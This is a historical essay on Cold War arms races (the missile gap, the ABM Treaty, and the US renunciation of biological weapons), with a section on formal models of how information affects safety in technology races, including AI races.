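In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study, the Gaither Report. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and recommended raising the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600.

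The intelligence forecasts were just as alarming. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, with thousands to follow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Army and Navy analysts doubted the forecasts, but their objections had little influence.

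Photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later wrote that the new intelligence estimate showed four Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, Plesetsk. The United States had about forty.

Ellsberg saw that the small size of the Soviet missile force was also evidence about Soviet aims. The years from 1959 to 1962 were Khrushchev's only chance to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, or to blackmail it with the threat of one. He could have built many more missiles but chose not to. Ellsberg had based years of work on the assumption that the Soviet Union, like Hitler's Germany, was bent on conquest. He concluded that this assumption had more or less collapsed.

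The discovery did not slow the race. The government classified the new estimate above top secret, so few of the people who had believed in the gap could read it. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Soviet leaders apparently took the speech as a deliberate humiliation in reply. The Americans used their better information to put pressure on the Soviet Union, but they could also have used it to slow down.

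They went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new solid-fuelled type, along with some older ones, well above what the Gaither panel had asked for when it believed in the gap. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961, gave one explanation in a 1967 speech. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few missiles but could have built many more, and he had no way of knowing that it would not. He argued that a cautious planner had to prepare for the larger force, but admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Like Groves in his letter to Dill, McNamara based his argument on what the rival might have later rather than what it had at the time, and photographs could not rule out that possibility.

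Domestic politics mattered too. John F. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans over the missile gap in the 1960 election campaign, and it is still unclear how far he believed in it. The Air Force wanted well over 1,000 missiles. The journalist David Halberstam reported that when Kennedy asked why he should buy 1,000 if fewer would do, McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the story is accurate, the two men privately no longer believed they needed 1,000 missiles to match the Soviet Union, but they bought them anyway.

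### Were the two sprints mistakes?

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that the United States twice raced against an opponent that was not racing. A version of his argument appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022 as *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. Germany had no bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter. He thinks the project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. The Soviet Union would also have taken longer to build its own bomb without American secrets to steal. The missile programme likewise brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

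Belfield speculates that the delay could have mattered a great deal, because if nuclear weapons had arrived only after Stalin's death in March 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing on international control. Belfield also points out that Einstein and Ellsberg came to regret their own parts. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. In 1954 he called signing the letter the "one great mistake" of his life, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb*.

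Einstein could not have known in 1939 how the German programme would turn out. Germany had excellent physicists, a uranium programme and a government that nobody wanted to see with such a weapon, so his choice was reasonable even if it turned out badly. Belfield concedes this, and says the scientists were "surely right" to push for the sprint in 1942, given the limited intelligence they had about Germany. He objects that the government did not have better intelligence, and that so few people reconsidered once it arrived.

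Belief in the missile gap is harder to defend in this way. Army and Navy analysts objected to the higher estimates at the time, and the Air Force stood to gain from them. But Khrushchev was lying about his missiles, and the Americans could not reliably check his claims until they had reconnaissance satellites.

Belfield's case is strongest on how the two sprints began. He suggests that better intelligence might have prevented or delayed them. That is possible for the bomb, although the Americans were already committed when Germany decided against building one in June 1942. It is doubtful for the missiles, because the United States had about forty ICBMs when it learned that the Soviet lead did not exist, and it built most of its force afterwards. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead explains the hurry of the late 1950s much better than it explains the thousand missiles of the 1960s.

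### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Belfield's first piece of advice is to make sure that there really is a race. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which knowing more about each other often does not lead rivals to take fewer foolish risks.

In the model, which was designed for AI, several teams compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers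 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, a team that cuts safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster likelier in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of x/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

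When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety level more than g below the leader's level s, where g is the leader's advantage in capability. Doing so would be worth just under s − g to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s on average, because the runner-up gets 1 − e if the leader succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore make overtaking unattractive with any safety level up to s = g/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it settles at a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A smaller lead makes disaster more likely.

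The third case lies between these: each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team then cuts corners because it suspects that it is behind, while a strong one can afford to be careful. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
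|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. When μ is 4, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and full information is riskier than private information. This is because two strong teams with full information become reckless whenever they are close in skill, while a reckless team with private information wins only if both teams are weak, which is rare.

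The last row is an exception. When enmity (e) and μ are both low, full information is safer than private information, because a runner-up that minds losing less gives up sooner. This exception deserves some caution, because the private-information formula still has weak teams skimping on safety when e is zero, even though they no longer care who wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of a race between two states, luck plays a part, and a number m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how reliably a better score brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 5 and 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one.

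They found that full information does harm only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In one simulation, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, full information was riskier only when m was above 6. Below that, luck mattered so much that close rivals gained little by cutting corners, and weak states could see that they had little hope of catching up. Knowing nothing remained at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

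Emery-Xu and colleagues think that decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures, and they use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans spent heavily and became less careful.

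The better intelligence Belfield wants might have calmed the Americans in 1942 by showing them the true state of the German program. But it might also have alarmed the Germans if they had learned what the Americans were doing. Germany had given up on building a bomb partly because it thought nobody else could build one, so its ignorance helped to keep it out of the race.

The ICBM race fits the theory less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues present it as a case of private information, in which the United States took risks because it thought it was far behind, and honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But they say their model covers races to develop new technology, in which states trade safety for speed, not the stockpiling of existing weapons. The United States built most of its Minuteman force through such stockpiling, after it knew it was ahead.

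Newer work gives some support to the idea that position in a race matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters varied the risk to the players themselves, and, as the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice.

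In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, no team can stay out of the race. Information can change how carefully a team builds the technology, but some team always builds it. The models therefore don't cover Rotblat's question in late 1944 of whether to build the bomb at all once there was nobody left to beat.

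## Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with missiles, and both were working on ways to shoot missiles down. The Soviet Union was ahead: it made the first successful interception in 1961 and then began to build a system, which the Americans called Galosh, to defend Moscow. Yet in 1972 the two governments agreed to give up nearly all such defences. American scientists had spent years arguing that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) would make both countries less safe, and had made the same case to Soviet colleagues at private meetings. Scholars still disagree about whether these arguments changed Soviet policy.

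### The case against defence

In a hypothetical example, two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile. A surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's missiles, and neither government thinks any gain is worth 200 nuclear explosions on its own territory. Without missile defences, the victim could still fire back its remaining 200 missiles, so neither country attacks.

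Now suppose that country A builds 500 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If country B attacks with everything it has, 500 warheads still get through. But if A attacks first, B has only 200 missiles left and A can stop them all. B therefore has reason to fear a first strike, even if A built the interceptors only to save lives. In a crisis, B also has a reason to fire before A can destroy its missiles.

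To deter A again, B needs 700 missiles to survive an attack: 500 to use up the interceptors and 200 to land. If only a fifth survive, B needs 3,500 in all, so it must build five new missiles for every interceptor. Putting four warheads on each old missile would be cheaper. But B would then have 4,000 warheads to aim at A's 1,000 missiles, and A would also have reason to fear a first strike.

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of how scientists influenced the 1972 treaty, separates two parts of the argument against missile defence. Defences speed up the arms race because the rival builds more warheads to overwhelm them, and they make a crisis more dangerous because the side that strikes first faces only weakened retaliation. By contrast, the three navies at the Washington conference of 1921–22 had made the Pacific safer by making defence easier.

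Many of the same scientists who called missile defence dangerous also said that it would not work. Both claims can be true only if the rival cannot be sure that the defence will fail and so prepares for the chance that it will succeed. The danger also depends on how many missiles there are. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, thought that defences would be extremely unsettling if each side had only one or two hundred missiles. If both sides had disarmed completely, he thought, defences might be a good thing, because they could stop the few weapons that somebody had hidden.

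### McNamara and Kosygin

McNamara, still secretary of defence, accepted the argument, but his generals did not. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), missile defence was one of five major issues on which he and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not agree. On 4 January 1967 President Johnson heard both sides, along with Wiesner and several other scientists. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that the scientists told him ABMs could not provide a real defence, and that Wiesner warned of overbuilding and higher casualties. McNamara's own department had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices to help American missiles get past Soviet defences, and he expected the Soviet Union to answer an American system in the same way.

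He put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch on 23 June 1967, during a summit at Glassboro, New Jersey. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says this was the first time the United States had presented it to Soviet leaders. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to a State Department summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin asked what mankind could hope to gain if the two countries banned defences and went on building everything else. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which he thought a commercial way to look at the problem. According to Time's *Foreign Relations*, his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the standard reply that the Soviet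 Union needed ABMs for protection against American missiles.

Kosygin said he would agree with McNamara on limits if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara replied that he was proposing this. Two days later Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin again objected that the Americans wanted to limit only defences, and added that he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

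Kosygin had heard the argument against missile defences before Glassboro, though people often tell the story of that meeting as a lesson he failed to understand. When British ministers told him that new defences lead to new offensive weapons, he replied that he fully understood the technicalities and the cost, according to a record of 1 March 1967 in the National Security Archive. His objection was also reasonable, since a limit on defences alone would have left the United States free to extend its lead in missiles.

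It is less clear why Kosygin kept making it. In March, American officials had told their NATO allies in the *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) that Moscow had agreed to explore limits on both kinds of weapon. In an August letter, also in the National Security Archive, an American diplomat in Moscow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the misunderstanding puzzled him, because Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage. Kosygin may have been poorly briefed, or he may have been stalling while Soviet factories caught up.

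### How the argument reached Moscow

Some Soviet officials distrusted missile defence well before Glassboro. In his memoirs, *On Libya Antimissile defense*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) describes his superior Kirill Novikov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's division for international organisations from 1964. Novikov thought it practically impossible to defend the whole country, and expected any attempt to provoke the United States into adding missiles. American officials had been suggesting a mutual ban since January 1964, when McNamara and William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Others approached Soviet scholars who took part in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957 to discuss nuclear dangers. Novikov told Timerbaev to collect all these approaches in a file.

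In late 1965 or early 1966, as Timerbaev remembers it, he took the matter to Gromyko, who understood it at once. Almost the next day Gromyko signed a proposal asking the Politburo to order a thorough study, though he crossed out the three-month deadline. Aleksandr Shchukin, an academician and one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet system, then called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask him how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about a deal covering both defences and offensive missiles, the same package that Kosygin would demand at Glassboro fifteen months later. Foster, an American official, was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

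The best evidence that the scientists' meetings changed anyone's mind is Rani's report that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who had met him before and after credited informal meetings in between, though they were judging their own success. No other Soviet scientist's change of mind is so well documented.

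A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of Pugwash, with the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as its American chairman. It sometimes met in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as one member recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is the American record of a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Doty said there that the security dilemma applied to missile defence, and that both sides often overreacted. As an example, his colleague George Rathjens said that the United States was perhaps overreacting to Soviet defences by putting multiple warheads on its missiles.

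The Soviet scientists accepted part of this. The academician Blagonravov asked the Americans to imagine a screen in the atmosphere that could paralyse any attack, and said everybody would surely consider it a good thing. He argued that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy, power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defence, but conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Shchukin agreed on both points and explained at length why improving one's defences was moral.

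The Americans had changed their position too. Khvostov, another Soviet member, said their willingness to discuss offence and defence together was very different from what he had heard at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner explained that the Americans had only begun to assess what ABMs would do at that time. Even Shchukin found the new approach hopeful. By the end of 1967, some influential Soviet scientists admitted that defences could drive up the number of missiles, and the Americans admitted that it would not be sensible to limit defences alone.

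### Safeguard and the Senate

By that time Johnson's government had decided to build a thin system anyway. Jack Ruina, another of the Americans in Moscow, said that its main purpose was to stop a small Chinese attack. He also said that Soviet policy strongly influenced the decision, because opponents found it hard to argue that the United States should hold back while the Soviet Union might go ahead.

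The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the Army planned to put some of them near the cities they were to protect. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter on the arms debates of the period, notes that residents of New Jersey objected because the launchers would make their neighbourhoods targets and leave a nuclear cloud above New York. People who lived near planned sites around Boston, Chicago and Seattle also protested. In the spring of 1969 President Nixon replaced the plan with a system called Safeguard, which would first guard missile silos in North Dakota and Montana. Hans Bethe and other physicists testified against missile defence in the Senate. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), the Senate divided evenly that August on whether to pay for the first two sites, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie.

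Not all of these opponents shared the scientists' theory. Someone could object to a nuclear missile near their home without believing it would provoke Moscow, and moving the site might be enough to satisfy them. According to Burr, Congress was reluctant because it worried about the arms race, distrusted the military-industrial complex and doubted the technology. Whatever the reasons for the opposition, Nixon could not get the money for a larger system.

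Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew the theory well, having heard Doty explain it at the Moscow meeting in 1967, when he was a Harvard professor. Yet in May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He agreed with the scientists that defences weaken retaliation, but he saw weaker Soviet retaliation as an advantage, because he suspected that an American president would be less resolute in a crisis if he faced heavier retaliation.

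He and Nixon also wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, which they hoped to exchange for Soviet concessions on offensive missiles.

### The terms of the treaty

Johnson and Kosygin had agreed in the summer of 1968 to begin talks on both kinds of weapon, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed, among other options, that each country should defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to approve more sites. When the Soviet delegation showed interest instead, the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, worried about what would happen to Safeguard if Congress found out.

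Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Article I, reprinted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred each country from defending its whole territory against missiles or preparing a base for doing so. Each could defend two sites, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and it restricted large radars, which take years to build and would have been the first sign of a national defence. An interim agreement signed at the same time froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

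Neither country wanted both of its permitted sites. The Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field, and Congress would not pay to defend Washington. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit, predicted that critics would complain of a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol on 3 July 1974, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The protocol's text, published by the United Nations, cut the allowance to one site each and gave each country the right to exchange one kind of site for the other. The Soviet Union kept Moscow. The United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon had it closed.

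The treaty probably did little to slow the building of offensive weapons. Rani points out that the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast after 1972 and finds it hard to believe that it would have grown much faster without the treaty.

### Why Moscow agreed

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that American specialists were central to the treaty. Leaders depended on theories because no two countries had ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, and a network of arms-control experts supplied those theories. The experts belonged to several factions but agreed on enough to compete successfully with rival schools. In Adler's account, politicians selected some of the experts' ideas, which persisted in American policy and spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments finally wrote them into the treaty. Adler presents this as a process of evolution, in opposition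 to theories that explain cooperation by the balance of power between states.

This account is weakest at the step where politicians selected the idea. McNamara adopted it, but Kissinger's advice to Nixon shows that the White House still had not done so in 1969. Nixon accepted strict limits after Congress made his own plan unaffordable and the arms control agency and State Department pressed for an agreement. The experts may have influenced the treaty more through senators who could refuse to fund missile defence than through those who negotiated with Moscow.

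In *Unarmed forces* (1999), Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews to trace the idea on the Soviet side. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial part in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. He also argues that outsiders found the Soviet system hard to enter, but that it could act quickly once they had persuaded its leaders. Timerbaev's memories fit the claim about access, since the Americans needed two years of approaches, and a sympathetic official to collect them, before the matter reached Gromyko. The claim about speed is only partly right. Gromyko signed almost at once, but Shchukin was still defending missile defence nearly two years later. American scientists could reach their leaders more easily but could not count on them to act on advice. Wiesner and his colleagues told the president in person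 that missile defence would fail, but within a year he had decided to build some.

Evangelista's argument also has a gap at its most important point, because very little evidence survives of what Soviet scientists told their leaders. Rani notes that the scientists had the right connections and that the leaders followed the Pugwash discussions. Soviet officials used the American argument with Americans, but perhaps only to make bargaining easier.

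A simpler explanation is that Moscow feared American technology and that Safeguard gave it a reason to bargain. In January 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviet delegates were worried about Safeguard and that their leader, Vladimir Semenov, considered ABMs destabilising. A government can dislike a rival's defences without having heard the arguments made at Pugwash. The Americans would also have had much less to trade without Agnew's vote.

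The dates don't fit this explanation well, however. Moscow first sounded out the Americans in March 1966, three years before Safeguard and before Johnson had decided to build anything. Fear of American defences explains why the Soviet Union wanted to limit them, but not why it accepted limits on its own so readily. The CIA observed in August 1970 that the Soviets had greatly reduced their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they realised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system. If they thought their own defences would fail, they had little to lose by giving them up, whether or not they also thought them dangerous.

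Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. The Soviet leaders may have lost faith in the technology and wanted some kind of agreement with Washington, in which case they would have signed without the scientists' help. Or they may still have had hopes for missile defence, in which case the scientists' warnings about stability were crucial. The CIA's finding favours the first possibility but does not rule out the scientists' influence. They had also been saying all along that a defence would be easy to overwhelm, and Novikov at least had concluded both this and that missile defence threatened stability.

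The two governments could also sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the 1972 treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage.

### The end of the treaty

In the 1980s, after Reagan had proposed a new missile defence, a committee of Soviet scientists asked American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel recalls that he and Jeremy Stone replied on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists that they wanted the 1972 treaty "strengthened rather than weakened".

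Republican administrations were less attached to the treaty. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and it did so on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Workers broke ground on a test site in Alaska a few days later. Bush and his advisers regarded the treaty as a relic of the Cold War and wanted protection against countries such as Iraq and North Korea. They could want this and still accept the old argument, which concerned a rival able to build thousands of warheads in response. Nixon had wanted similar protection against China in 1969, but Congress had stood in his way. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that American leaders no longer believed missile defence was dangerous, since several of those who signed the treaty had never been mainly concerned with that danger.

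Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). Russia still had far more warheads than the planned American system could stop. But in March 2018, President Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and said Russia had built them because the United States had left the treaty. He may have had other reasons, but this was the reaction that Doty and Wiesner had warned of in Moscow fifty years before.

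## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, even though a secret Soviet programme would be hard to detect. The 1972 treaty on missile defence relied partly on satellites to check compliance, because a radar the size of a large building is hard to hide, but a laboratory that works on biological weapons looks much like one that works on vaccines. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

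Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. But his advisers had come to doubt that giving it up was much of a sacrifice.

### The sheep and the policy review

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after an Army aircraft tested nerve gas at the nearby Dugway proving ground. In Vietnam, American forces were destroying forests and crops with herbicides and using thousands of tons of tear gas, mostly to support ordinary attacks. A 1969 newspaper editorial, quoted in a CBW Events chronology, asked why the Army's precautions had failed in Utah and argued that using chemicals in Vietnam violated the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement not to use gas or germs in war. The United States had signed but not ratified the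 Protocol.

On 30 April 1969 the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, told Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the weapons, the policy behind them and the country's "public posture". In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered a review, due by 5 September. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird's own department delayed the review and that the United States was under pressure from abroad. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union wanted a ban that covered chemical weapons too, and the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled position.

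The agencies met in the White House on 30 October. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) lists attendees from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and the president's science office, with Kissinger as chair. They had a staff summary, written for the council, which stated that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

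### The case for giving them up

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against biological weapons for several years. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he says his interest began in 1963, when he spent the summer at the arms control agency. An officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre, told him that germ weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to develop them. The United States, unlike most countries, could afford nuclear weapons, so it had nothing to gain from a cheap alternative.

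Meselson presented the argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the same day that Laird approached Kissinger. The printed version, in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, includes the senators' objections. The chairman, J. William Fulbright, had the dispute over missile defence in mind, and asked why the Russians couldn't simply use germs if they wanted to destroy the country in a first strike. Meselson answered that this would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear attack, because it would leave every American missile intact for retaliation. Senator Stuart Symington objected that the Americans might not know who had attacked them. Meselson replied that no attacker could count on that, but he conceded that smaller attacks were more realistic and that a country without nuclear weapons might use germ weapons as a deterrent.

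In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, written that September, Meselson (1969) warned that countries that kept to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, then awaiting ratification, could turn to biological weapons instead. He believed that none had done so yet. He argued that American research and testing encouraged them to think that others would use biological weapons, whereas a binding promise would discourage them. The United States would "lose nothing" by giving up the option of using lethal biological weapons first, he wrote, because its nuclear forces already gave it the ability to retaliate.

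In the payoff example, this argument lowers the value of a lone lead and raises d, which here stands for the spread of the weapon to other countries. On this view, the United States did not need to wait for a Soviet promise. The argument was weaker for chemical weapons. Meselson thought that soldiers facing an enemy with nerve gas needed protective equipment and some ability to retaliate with chemical weapons.

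### From the scientists to the president

Kissinger and Meselson were friends from Harvard. In an interview, Meselson recalled meeting Kissinger by chance at Boston airport after the 1968 election, when Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The interview contains some errors in dates and names, but letters from 1969 confirm that they were in contact.

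On 25 July 1969 Meselson and Paul Doty, who had discussed missile defence with Soviet scientists in Moscow, led a conference on chemical and biological weapons near Boston. Slater (1969), a letter to Kissinger from the president of the Salk Institute, reports that the participants thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States should ban them unilaterally. The list of participants includes Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, who later briefed Kissinger on what each agency was likely to want. The scientists' views could therefore also reach Kissinger through Guhin, even if Kissinger did not read their papers.

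Laird had already conceded a good deal. He told his staff that summer to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. The Joint Chiefs were the main opponents of a complete renunciation, according to the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Even they apparently saw no immediate practical use for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but they wanted to keep the option open. Meselson thought they disliked the precedent of giving up any weapon.

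Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that he would never use them and would answer a germ attack on the United States with nuclear weapons. If Safire remembered correctly, Nixon had privately accepted the core of the scientists' argument.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) set out the new policy. The United States renounced all biological warfare and would dispose of its stocks. It kept chemical weapons for retaliation but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Nixon would also ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

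Nixon kept the chemicals that people were protesting about and gave up biological weapons, which had played no part in the sheep deaths or the Vietnam War. Public pressure helps explain why there was a review, but not why he gave up only biological weapons. The scientists' argument explains that choice, because it distinguished between the two kinds of weapon in much the same way as Nixon did. Giving up biological weapons also let him please his critics without interfering with the war, as a ban on tear gas would have done.

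Kissinger gave another explanation when Meselson telephoned him on the evening of the announcement. According to notes kept with Slater's letter, he said that the government had worked quietly, which made it hard for opponents to organise. Senator Borah, by contrast, had forced Harding to act in 1921 by campaigning publicly.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons had left the status of toxins unclear, and the agencies disagreed about whether they were chemical or biological. In February 1970 he renounced toxins too, however they were made. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper on the subject, and he says Kissinger later told him that only one section had mattered to the president. That section concerned the credibility Nixon now had to protect, and it borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial that asked how he could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. In an email to the historian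 Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) placed himself "on the periphery" and gave Kissinger much of the credit for making each agency argue both for and against every option.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban the development, production and possession of a whole class of weapons. It had no inspection system. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

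The Americans could accept this because they had already given up biological weapons for reasons that did not depend on Soviet behaviour. If such weapons added little to a nuclear power's strength, Soviet cheating would not greatly increase the danger. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States withdrew from the talks in 2001. In his interview with Statecraft, Meselson blames the American drug companies' association, which opposed visits to factories. He says the head of Merck told him, too late, that he would have welcomed the visits.

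Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because Nixon's order allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. The exception was reasonable, since nobody can prepare a defence without knowing what to expect, but it meant that even an American laboratory that followed the order might do work that a Soviet officer would find suspicious.

### The Soviet programme

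The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the Convention, the government created a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The network made some real medicines and vaccines, which gave it cover. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

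The outside world got one strong clue in the spring of 1979, when more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for some years. In 1992 he took a team to the city, and in 1994 they reported that most of the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. He was uncertain for so long partly because the treaty provided for no inspectors, and he could not visit the site freely while the Soviet Union existed. His case also shows that an expert who is right about a weapon's value may still misjudge whether a rival has it.

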